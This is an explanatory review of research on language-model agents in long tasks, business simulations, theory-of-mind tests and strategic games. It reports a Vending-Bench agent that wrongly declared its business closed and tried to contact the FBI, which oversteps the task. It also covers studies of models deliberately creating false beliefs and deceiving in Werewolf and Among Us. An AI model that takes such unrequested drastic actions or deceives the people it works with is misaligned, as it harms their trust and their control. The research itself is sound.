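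Part of this gap comes from how the two measures define an hour of work. METR times people who are new to a project, who take longer than someone who already knows the code. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take a newcomer a day or two. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program tests it. Some of the tasks at OpenAI may have been impossible for anyone.

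Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six current models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them did any task as well as Epoch AI expects its employees to. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The models tended to rely on their first attempts in research tasks. That would matter less in software, where a failing test makes an agent try again.

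### How errors add up

Long tasks may be hard because the chance of an error grows with each step. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single error ruins the result. The agent then succeeds with probability $p^n$. On tasks with 100 steps, it succeeds 37% of the time if $p = 0.99$ and 90% of the time if $p = 0.999$.

Catching errors can produce the same improvement. If an agent makes a mistake at one step in a hundred but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them, its effective $p$ rises from 0.99 to 0.999. Tests and error messages help agents recover from many mistakes in code, but no error message alerts an agent that has promised a customer an unrealistic delivery date.

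The calculation can be tested against METR's data. If an agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success would fall as $P(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the failure rate. The lengths at which it succeeds 50% and 80% of the time would be

$$t_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}, \qquad t_{80} = \frac{\ln 1.25}{\lambda} \approx 0.32\, t_{50}.$$

The 80% horizon would therefore always be about a third of the 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's original figures for o3 and GPT-5. The table adds METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

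| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon with a constant failure rate | 80% horizon published by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

All three published values are shorter than a constant failure rate would predict, and the one for Opus 4.6 is less than a quarter of the prediction. The agents fail more short tasks and complete more long ones than they would at a constant failure rate. On METR's fitted curve, GPT-5 has a 20% chance of completing a 12.5-hour task, compared with about 2% under a constant failure rate.

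The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary greatly in how hard they are for an agent. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the failure rate were constant, the agent would have a 50% chance of success on every task at its time horizon. Six runs of the same task would then all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time, compared with the two thirds that METR observed. Most failures therefore happen because the task requires something the agent cannot do, rather than because of bad luck. An agent with a long time horizon may still fail a particular 20-minute job, but a few trials of that job would be quite informative.

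The formula $p^n$ also assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that they only had to carry out simple steps in sequence. Models made more mistakes when the context already contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering were much less affected.

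### Simulated businesses

Errors of this kind are easy to see in a long simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents 500 dollars and a vending machine that cost 2 dollars a day to operate. The agents had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and restock the machine. The scaffold put the last 30,000 tokens of history into each prompt and provided databases for keeping notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

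Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory. The only human participant, who had five hours and no previous knowledge of the task, reached $844. But the model's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with, and in at least one run it sold nothing. In its best run, it tracked the sales of each product and worked out that more people bought drinks at weekends. Even in that run, it ordered new goods when the machine ran low instead of using those already in storage.

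The shortest run went wrong because the agent assumed its orders had arrived when they had not, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It then wrongly concluded that ten days without sales meant the business had failed, and announced that it was closing. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the agent tried to contact the FBI. All the models had runs that derailed, and these runs rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so lack of space for the history does not seem to be the cause. Sinha and colleagues' result may explain them instead, since each later step builds on a context that already contains the mistake.

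In the year-long *Vending-Bench 2*, agents face late deliveries and refund demands as well as the dishonest suppliers described earlier. Its leaderboard ranks models by their average bank balance over five runs, which hides the kind of spread that Backlund and Petersson found. Andon Labs estimates that a skilled person with a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, though this figure doesn't come from an actual attempt. According to Epoch AI, even the top models earn only a small fraction of that.

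In CEO-Bench, an agent runs a fictional startup for 500 days, writing Python code to control the company's prices, marketing and budget. The strongest agents wrote programs that forecast customer losses and future cash under different scenarios. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than their starting $1 million, and a fixed-rule program beat every model. That comparison may be a little unfair, because whoever writes the rules can build in knowledge of the simulation that an agent has to discover. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

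Scoring explains some of the difference between these results and the earlier ones. Any valid plan solves a puzzle and a software task has a pass mark, but a business can always earn more. An agent may keep its machine stocked and pay its bills but still make only a tenth of the possible profit. Puzzles that require the shortest plan are more comparable to the business simulations, and classical planners still easily outperform LLM agents on them.

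The other main difference between software work and running a business is how quickly the agent gets feedback. An agent that writes code can run it and see at once whether it works. A shop may sell a faulty product for weeks before the refunds and bad reviews arrive, and by then the agent has made hundreds of other decisions and must work out which one caused the problem. The judgement tasks in METR's update are difficult for a similar reason.

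*MerchantBench* builds in this delay. An agent runs an online shop for 365 simulated days, with products taken from 98,843 real records. It gets news from suppliers promptly but learns the outcomes of its orders late, so it has to track each order and reconsider earlier decisions. Eight models, each with two scaffolds, completed 48 runs. The best combination of model and scaffold ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. With only about three runs per combination, the ranking of the models is uncertain, but such a large gap between agents and humans is unlikely to be due to chance.

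Many of the agents failed without a dramatic breakdown. Some gradually stopped acting, which is possible in a simulation because an agent can always let another day pass. In the original *Vending-Bench*, too, every model used its tools less as time went on. Other agents checked fewer parts of the business over time or did not respond to late feedback. Some reinforced wrong assumptions through their own memory. For example, an agent that notes after one bad week that cola doesn't sell may stop ordering it, and then never see the sales that would prove the note wrong.

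## What models infer about other minds in tests

An agent that orders from a new supplier may need to work out what the supplier believes about the agent's plans. This ability is hard to measure in a year-long business simulation, because profits also depend on prices, stock and luck. Researchers therefore mostly use short stories and simple games, in which they know exactly what each character has seen.

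### The false-belief test

In the classic story, a boy called Maxi helps his mother put chocolate in the blue cupboard and then goes out to play. While he is away, she moves it to the green cupboard. When he comes home, Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, because he doesn't know about the move. To answer correctly, a child has to distinguish where the chocolate is from where Maxi thinks it is. When psychologists told children a version of this story in the early 1980s, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged 4 to 6 and 86% of those aged 6 to 9, according to van Duijn and colleagues.

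Maxi's mistaken belief is first-order, which means it is about the world. A second-order belief is about another person's belief. Suppose Anna and Ben put a cake in the fridge and Ben leaves the room. Anna then moves the cake to a shelf, without noticing that Ben is watching through the window. Ben knows the cake is on the shelf, but Anna thinks he believes it is still in the fridge. Third- and fourth-order questions add more people to this chain of beliefs.

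### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed these tests without being trained to. He suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning language. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman replied that small changes to the stories made the models fail. For example, if the cupboards have transparent doors, Maxi can see the chocolate in the green one, so the familiar answer is wrong.

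The original stories and their answers are widely available online, so a model could pass from memory. *ToMBench* (2024) compared the models to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compared models with people on several tests. According to a summary by Mittal (2026) in *Triadic Werewolf*, a study of a social deduction game, GPT-4 matched people on classic false-belief stories but was worse at detecting a faux pas. By then, researchers disagreed about what passing the standard test meant, but few disputed that large models could pass it.

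### Altered and longer stories

If a model has only learned how false-belief stories usually end, it should answer incorrectly when the character sees the object being moved. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 open models on stories in which the character sees the move and stories in which the character misses it. They used 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, and checked that the scenarios did not appear in the OLMo models' training data, which is public. Larger models did better when the character had missed the move but worse when the character had seen it.

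The wording of the last sentence also affected performance. Models did better on false beliefs when it began "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the" than when it began "Maxi goes to get the chocolate from the". On true beliefs, "thinks" made them worse. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest this is because people tend to write "thinks" when a belief may be wrong and "knows" when it is right, so "thinks" makes the model more likely to choose the location where the object isn't. People show a similar but weaker tendency.

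Newer models pass the standard false-belief test almost perfectly. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave about 100% probability to the container where the character believed the object was, at all three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-4o-mini gave it only 12% to 35%. But the character's belief was always false, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-5 would answer if she had watched the object being moved.

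Long chains of belief seem to offer a harder test, but You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, found that many of these questions are easier than they look. If Anna, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch the cake move and see each other watching, then "Where does Anna think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has the same answer as "Where is the cake?" They therefore count the events that a question depends on. For a chain of $k$ people, let $s_j$ be the latest event that settles the belief described by the first $j$ names. The effective order is the number of different events:

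$$r = |\{s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_k\}| \le k.$$

In the example with four witnesses, one event determines every belief, so $r = 1$. In the story with the window, the move to the shelf determines what Anna thinks, and the earlier trip to the fridge determines what Anna thinks Ben thinks, so $r = 2$. In Hi-ToM, a widely used benchmark, only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions have an effective order of four, and 85% have a right answer that is also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location.

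You and colleagues then wrote 1,000 questions whose effective order always equals the length of the chain. When four recent models had to answer directly, their average accuracy fell from 73.5% at first order to 20.0% at fourth. GPT-6 Sol, the best of them, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. People answered only about 9% of the fourth- and fifth-order questions correctly, but they could not reread the stories, while the models had the full text in context. Because the deepest belief usually depends on an early event, a model can sometimes answer correctly by just naming an early location. This shortcut may explain why GPT-6 Sol did slightly better at fifth order than at fourth.

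Extended thinking raised the models' average to 60.5% at fourth order on the prose versions of the stories. This seems to contradict *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which found that more reasoning made models worse. OpenAI o3's accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest, and DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. However, the team capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever it could, which is roughly the length of those responses, so some of the errors may be responses cut off before the model reached an answer. Hi-ToM also has faulty answer keys. According to You and colleagues, 138 of its 600 questions have two conflicting official answers, including 55 of the 120 at fourth order. The newer 60.5% result is therefore the better guide to current models.

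### Knowing a belief and acting on it

An agent needs to do more than answer questions about beliefs. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most benchmarks are broken because they measure only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to them. They measure it by regret, the reward an agent loses by not playing the best response to its actual partner over $T$ rounds:

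$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the agent's reward in round $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ is the reward from the best response. The simplest test was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, so random play has an average regret of 1 per round. LLaMA-2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. Acting on those predictions would have given it a regret of about 0.05 per round, but its actual regret was 0.97, almost the same as for random play. Mixtral, a newer model, had a regret of 0.54, and a simple program that counts past moves had 0.08.

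These models are now old, and the researchers asked for predictions and moves in separate prompts, so a model might have chosen better if it had just written "he will play rock". But a similar gap appears when later models answer questions about everyday life. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, Mary takes a can of Pringles to the supermarket checkout without knowing that the crisps inside are mouldy. The questions are whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once the model is told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including results for GPT-5 that the team added later.

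| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, so it usually judged people as if they knew the hidden fact. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o predicted that her neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It gave the same answer when it reasoned step by step, because it considered the danger but not whether the neighbour knew about it.

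When Gu and colleagues put each model's own answer about what the person knew back into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o also improved, but only to 42.2% on judgement. Sonnet could evidently make the right prediction once the prompt included the relevant belief.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, examined whether smaller models lack this ability or fail to use it. Llama 3.1 8B recognised what people knew in 99.4% of the same stories but predicted their behaviour in only 28.9%. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, and a brief weight update on a solved example raised it further to 69.7%. Solved examples in the prompt brought it to 66.0% but lowered the model's score on judgement from 26.2% to 14.0%. Some of the failure is therefore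 easy to fix, though a fix for one kind of question may not work for another. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so the scores also depend on the method of testing.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual test by giving a model beliefs to produce in other characters. For example, it might have to make Liam believe that a file is in the office when it is really in the kitchen. The model cannot talk to the characters, but it can control what each of them sees by moving people and objects between rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants, although its results varied more between settings such as a hospital and a hotel. Both people and models found false beliefs harder to produce than true ones. On false-belief goals,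 Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about one-eighth as high when it had to act as when it only answered questions, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both.

GPT-5 can arrange events to create a false belief, yet it mispredicts what shoppers will do in about a third of much simpler stories. The most likely reason is that the instructions in the first task specify which beliefs to produce, while the question about the shopper doesn't mention belief. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models may use what they know about beliefs only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. If so, a model might not use that knowledge when reading a supplier's email, which usually looks like a question about price and delivery.

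### Watching a game without playing it

Agents often have to infer how someone behaves from a series of actions. *Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025) describes a test in which a model watches two players of rock-paper-scissors and names the strategy each is using. The 19 possible strategies include always playing rock, mixing the three moves in fixed proportions, and reacting to the previous round, for instance by copying the opponent's last move. The model revises and explains its guesses as the rounds go by. Because the model only watches, the test measures its ability to recognise a strategy separately from its ability to exploit one, whereas a player's win rate combines the two.

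The scoring compares the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss under the model's guess, $\hat p_c$, with the true ones, $p_c^*$. One of its three components is the Brier score, $\sum_c (\hat p_c - p_c^*)^2$, which is zero for a perfect forecast. A model can score zero even if it mistakes one player's strategy. If the other player chooses completely at random, and the model recognises this, it will correctly give each outcome a probability of one third whatever strategy it attributes to the first. Wang and Liu therefore also count how often the model identifies the strategies. The test still covers only literal theory of mind, because the observer never has to choose a move.

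### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's internal activity. They train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict one fact from this activity, such as where Maxi thinks the chocolate is. Van Duijn and colleagues describe experiments by Zhu and colleagues (2024) on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Their probes could separately predict a character's belief and the true state of the world. When Zhu and colleagues shifted the activity along the directions the probes had found, the models' answers changed, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on. Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) found that such probes were more accurate on larger models. Irrelevant changes to the prompt also altered the probes' readings of other people's beliefs, while readings of the true situation stayed fairly stable.

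A successful probe shows that the information is available, but the model may not use it, as happened in some of the rhyme experiments. If changing the activity changes the answer, that is stronger evidence, but it still doesn't show that the model has a general way of working out beliefs. In many of these stories, a character with a false belief thinks the object is still in its first location, so a change that makes the model treat Maxi's belief as false may be hard to distinguish from one that just makes it name the first location.

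You et al. tested more directly which parts of a story Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B relied on by blocking the models' access to one paragraph at a time. When a model had answered correctly, blocking the paragraph with the deciding event made its answer at least 160,000 times less likely, while blocking the events behind shorter chains of beliefs had much less effect. When a model had given the answer to a shorter question, blocking the paragraph behind that shorter chain usually had the largest effect. On fourth-order questions, such answers made up 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's. Many errors therefore came from following only part of the chain of beliefs.

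The same study had models list who saw each event and who knew about it, then used an ordinary program to work out the beliefs from the list. With extended thinking, this raised average accuracy on fourth-order belief questions from 60.5% to 83.2%. On a subset of 90 questions, the program made no errors when given correct lists, so the remaining mistakes there came from the models' reading of the story.

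### Tracking beliefs or matching stories

Models may work out what each character believes from what that character has seen, or they may recognise a type of story and give its usual answer. GPT-5's success at creating beliefs favours the first explanation, because it had to arrange the events itself rather than recall an ending. The blocking experiments also favour it, since correct answers depended on the event that settled the belief. The second explanation accounts better for the larger models' errors when a character has seen everything, and for the effect of the word "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues traced that effect to an internal pattern associated with the word by changing the pattern directly. They also point out that learned associations can interfere with real reasoning about beliefs without replacing it. A mixture of the two explanations fits the evidence best, with models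 tracking beliefs over short chains but using the wording as a cue for when to do so.

More false-belief stories with the usual ending will not show how much each contributes. A better test would change one detail that affects what a character knows, such as making a door transparent, and separately change details that don't. A model that tracks beliefs should change its answer only in the first case. It should also give consistent answers about where Maxi will look, whether he will be surprised and whether his search is sensible. Overall agreement with human reasoning can be misleading. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026), GPT-4o's predictions of a character's actions best fitted a model that combined beliefs, desires and costs, but that model predicted the same action, opening the nearer box, in 85% of cases.

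Researchers could test this consistency by intervening inside the model. If they changed only its representation of where Maxi believes the chocolate is, all the answers that depend on his belief should change together, while answers about where the chocolate really is should stay the same. For agents, van Duijn and colleagues propose making such changes during Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Nobody asks the players what their partners believe, so a change in the model's next move would show that it was using the belief to decide how to act. As far as van Duijn and colleagues know, no one has tried this yet.

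## How agents use theory of mind in games and negotiation

Games measure functional theory of mind, because the score depends on how an agent acts on what it infers about the other player. Some games require much more of this ability than others.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's score and the second is B's.

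| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| A defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

If B cooperates, A gets 8 points for cooperating and 10 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, so in a single round A doesn't need to know anything about B. Predicting B's behaviour matters more when the same players meet repeatedly, because B may later punish a defection or reward cooperation.

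In a coordination game, the players do best if they choose the same option. In the traditional example, the Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other prefers ballet.

| | B chooses football | B chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Even in a single round, A needs to estimate B's choice correctly to make the best move. Let $q$ be the probability that B chooses football. A can expect $10q$ points from football and $7(1-q)$ from ballet, so football is better only if $q$ is above $7/17$, or about 0.41. If the couple have been taking turns and went to football last time, $q$ is low, and A should choose ballet despite liking it less.

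### Predicting a partner and acting on it

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models play each other in 1,224 games of ten rounds. GPT-4 did best overall, earning 87% of the highest possible score in games of the prisoner's dilemma type and 80% in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes. These percentages are hard to compare, because the highest possible score is reached only if the other player always does what suits GPT-4. Two players who take turns perfectly in the Battle of the Sexes average 8.5 points a round, only 85% of that maximum.

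GPT-4 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again and earned 90 points, whereas forgiving it would have earned 72. So GPT-4 scored high without having to adapt to its partner. When the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 did start cooperating again.

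GPT-4 played the Battle of the Sexes against a program that alternated between football and ballet. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so they coordinated in only half the rounds and it earned 50 points, when taking turns would have earned it 85. GPT-4 could recognise the pattern. When asked to predict the program's moves, it did so correctly from the fifth round onwards, and from the third when it only watched the game. When told to predict the program's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from the fifth round.

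The team then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4. Those who faced the version that predicted their move before choosing its own scored higher in the Battle of the Sexes and were more likely to think they were playing with a person. Their scores in the prisoner's dilemma were about the same, as expected in a game where defecting earns more points whatever the other player does.

Asking for a prediction does not always help this much. Riemer and colleagues tried a similar prompt with Mistral Large 2, against partners that always made the same move. In rock-paper-scissors, the model scored 0.13 points a round less than the best response would have, close to the 0.08 it would have lost by acting on its predictions. In the Battle of the Sexes, it predicted 95% of its partner's moves correctly but scored 1.72 points a round less than the best response. Acting on its predictions would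 have reduced that gap to 0.42. Current reasoning models may make such predictions without being asked, but they could still fail to use them.

### Differences between models

Whether cooperation pays in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on how long the match is likely to last. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ended each match with a fixed probability $p$ after every round and told the models what $p$ was. They used 3 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a player who cooperates. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects for the rest of the match. Ignoring the limit of 30 rounds, the expected scores are

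$$\text{always cooperate: } \frac{3}{p}, \qquad \text{always defect: } 5 + \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Cooperating is better when $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.1$ it earns 30 points compared with 14 for defecting, but at $p = 0.75$ it earns 4 compared with 5.3.

In most of the seven tournaments, two copies each of ten classic programs and two language models played each other over five phases. Players that scored well in one phase got more copies in the next, and those that scored badly could die out. The table shows how often the two newer models cooperated.

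| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini adapted to the very short matches and ended with 16 of the 24 places, while GPT-4o-mini died out by the third phase. But Gemini could have inferred from $p$ alone that it should defect against any opponent. Longer matches are a better test of opponent modelling. With these two models and $p = 0.1$, the most successful player was a simple program that assigned probabilities to four strategies, updated them by Bayes' rule after each move, and played the best response to the most likely one. It grew from two copies to seven, while GPT-4o-mini reached three and Gemini stayed at two. Such programs make a model's success easier to interpret, because every player faces the same programs, whose strategies are known.

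A final tournament added Claude 3 Haiku, which was the most forgiving of the three models and ended with five copies to GPT-4o-mini's three. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the companies' models have distinct and persistent strategic styles. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one or two small models per company and a single run of each tournament.

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise four strategies from records of play, because the share of cooperative moves doesn't show how a player reacts to others. One strategy always cooperates and another always defects. Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move, and win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. The program identified the correct strategy in about 94% of artificial records, even when 5% of the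 moves were random.

Win-stay, lose-shift was the most common label for games played by Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%), while always cooperate was the most common for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%). No label was clearly the most common for Mistral Large. These results cover only the games that the program labelled with more than 90% confidence. They also depend on how the researchers treat ambiguous games. For example, if both players cooperate for ten rounds, three of the four strategies fit the record equally well.

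Huynh and colleagues also found that details irrelevant to strategy changed how the models played. Scaling every payoff by the same number does not change the best move, yet when the team divided the payoffs by ten, GPT-4o defected more and Mistral Large defected less. The direction of these effects is uncertain because the paper describes the payoffs sometimes as rewards and sometimes as penalties. In another game, three players decided whether to contribute 10 points to a pot, which the game then multiplied and split equally among them. If the multiplier is 2, a player who contributes adds 20 points to the pot but loses 3.3 points overall. When told to be cooperative, GPT-4o contributed much more often in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large's rate was nearly the same in both. Predictions of GPT-4o's behavior based on its games in English could therefore be wrong in Vietnamese.

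### Poker players that take notes

In these short games, the scaffold can put the whole history in the prompt. Over a longer game, an agent may need to keep its own notes on each opponent. *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) tested this in Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with partly hidden cards, where players can bluff by betting as if a weak hand were strong. In each session, three agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 played up to 100 hands. The experiment varied whether agents could keep notes in a file between hands and whether they received advice on poker strategy. There were five sessions for each of the four combinations, and the 20 sessions gave about 6,000 observations of an agent playing a hand.

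Lin and Hou looked for opponent models, meaning descriptions of how a particular player behaves, and scored them on six levels.

| Level | What the notes contain |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about a particular opponent |
| 1 | A frequency, such as how often the opponent folds |
| 2 | A trait, such as "aggressive player" |
| 3 | A prediction of what the opponent will do in a given situation |
| 4 | A plan based on such a prediction |
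| 5 | An estimate of what the opponent thinks of the agent |

Claude Sonnet 4 did the scoring. GPT-4o rescored a sample of 127 of the 2,950 saved notes, giving the same level as Claude in 79.5% of cases and never differing by more than one level. The next table gives the main results, where "opening moves" are those made before the shared cards appear and "the chart" is a simple guide to which hands to play.

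| Notes | Strategy advice | Average highest level | Opening moves that followed the chart | Hands with a bluff based on an opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3.0 | 67% | 18.2% |
| Yes | No | 2.8 | 68% | 11.6% |
| No | Yes | 0 | 79% | 0% |
| No | No | 0 | 78% | 0% |

Lin and Hou also report that individual agents often reached level 5, which is hard to reconcile with averages of about 3. They conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this behaviour. However, they scored the agents' notes and did not let agents without memory create any files, so those agents would have scored zero even if they had modelled their opponents while reasoning about a hand. Even the prompt without strategy advice told agents to track their opponents, so the behaviour was not entirely spontaneous.

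The agents' play provides better evidence that the notes mattered. After an agent first described an opponent, its betting against that player changed about twice as much as the betting of agents without notes did at arbitrary points, though one of the statistical tests found no significant difference. However, only 55.4% of the 56 descriptions were right about how the opponent differed from the average player, which is no better than chance. More emphatic descriptions did tend to be about more unusual players. All three agents ran on the same model, so they may not have differed much.

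According to Lin and Hou, agents that kept notes departed from game-theoretically optimal play, which no opponent can exploit, to take advantage of particular opponents. One agent noted that an opponent tended to fold when others bet aggressively, then made that opponent fold by raising three times with a weak hand. But Lin and Hou judged departures against a chart of recommended hands that is only a cautious rule of thumb for larger tables. They acknowledge that optimal play with three players involves many more hands than the chart recommends. Some of the departures may therefore have been improvements.

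It is also unclear whether exploiting opponents increased an agent's winnings. In each session either all three agents had notes or none did, and in poker one player's winnings are another's losses, so notes could not raise all three agents' winnings at once. Seating one agent with notes against two without would test this better, if the agents took turns having the notes.

### Winning because others fail

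An agent can also win because its opponents make invalid moves. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents, which played 29,571 games of four kinds:

- In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. The larger force wins each battlefield, so a player benefits from guessing where the opponent will be weak.
- A prisoner's dilemma for three players lets them exchange messages before each choice.
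- In Codenames, one member of each team gives a one-word clue and a number, and a teammate must work out which words on the board it refers to.
- In Secret Mafia, a hidden minority eliminates players at night, and everyone discusses and votes on whom to expel during the day.

Each agent's rating rose or fell depending on how surprising its results were, given the other players' ratings. This adjusts for opponents' strength but doesn't show why an agent won. Many agents had trouble following the rules. In Secret Mafia, a few models made so many errors that the ranking partly measured which agents could survive other players' mistakes. Errors also affected the ranking in Codenames, but they had much less effect on the results in Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma.

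To reduce this problem, the organisers released a fixed set of highly ranked agents that rarely cause errors. New agents can play them on a schedule that balances the roles, and the results include which agent caused each error. A win may still depend more on the scaffold than on the model, because the best entries relied heavily on structure that their developers had built around the model. For example, a scaffold that counts an opponent's past troop placements in Colonel Blotto already does some of the opponent modelling.

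### Deceiving and detecting deception

Hidden-role games seem to directly test whether models are better at deceiving others or at detecting deception. In the usual version of Werewolf, a few werewolves kill a villager each night and pose as villagers by day, when everyone votes on whom to expel. A villager can do well by voting for whoever looks most suspicious, without thinking about what anyone wants.

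Mittal made this harder by adding a Jester, who wins only if the other players vote him out. Each game had six villagers, a doctor who can protect one person each night, two werewolves and the Jester. Both the villagers and the werewolves lose if the Jester wins, so everyone else should avoid voting for him. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B each played 20 games, with the same model in all ten roles. The Jester won 55% of the 60 games, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. GPT-4.1's werewolves helped vote him out on the first day in 60% to 70% of games, although their prompt included a warning that a suspicious player might be the Jester.

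To test whether GPT-4.1 was just bad at Werewolf, Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager and kept the rest of the game the same. The villagers then won all 11 games, compared with 35% of comparable games with the Jester. Poor play in general or trouble with the format would have affected both versions, so the difference suggests that GPT-4.1 followed signs of suspicion without considering what each player stood to gain.

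The werewolves had enough information to do better. In all three models' games, the Jester and the werewolves were suspected about equally, and much more than the villagers and the doctor. A werewolf knows who its partner is, so any other strongly suspected player is quite likely to be the Jester.

In half of the games, the Jester could also read lessons that the same model had written after earlier games. DeepSeek's Jester won 70% of games with these lessons and 30% without, and Llama's won 60% with them and 40% without. With the lessons, GPT-4.1's win rate as Jester fell from 70% to 60%, but in a larger set of games with randomly assigned roles it rose from 63% to 93%. The main experiment had only ten games per condition, so small differences in its results mean little.

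In Among Us, crewmates try to finish tasks while impostors secretly kill them. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss whom they suspect and vote on whom to expel. The crew wins by completing all tasks or expelling every impostor, and the impostors win once they equal the remaining crew in number. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) ran 1,100 text-based games with four to eight players, all controlled by Llama 3.2. Gemini classified the players' statements, and its deception labels matched those of human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 statements.

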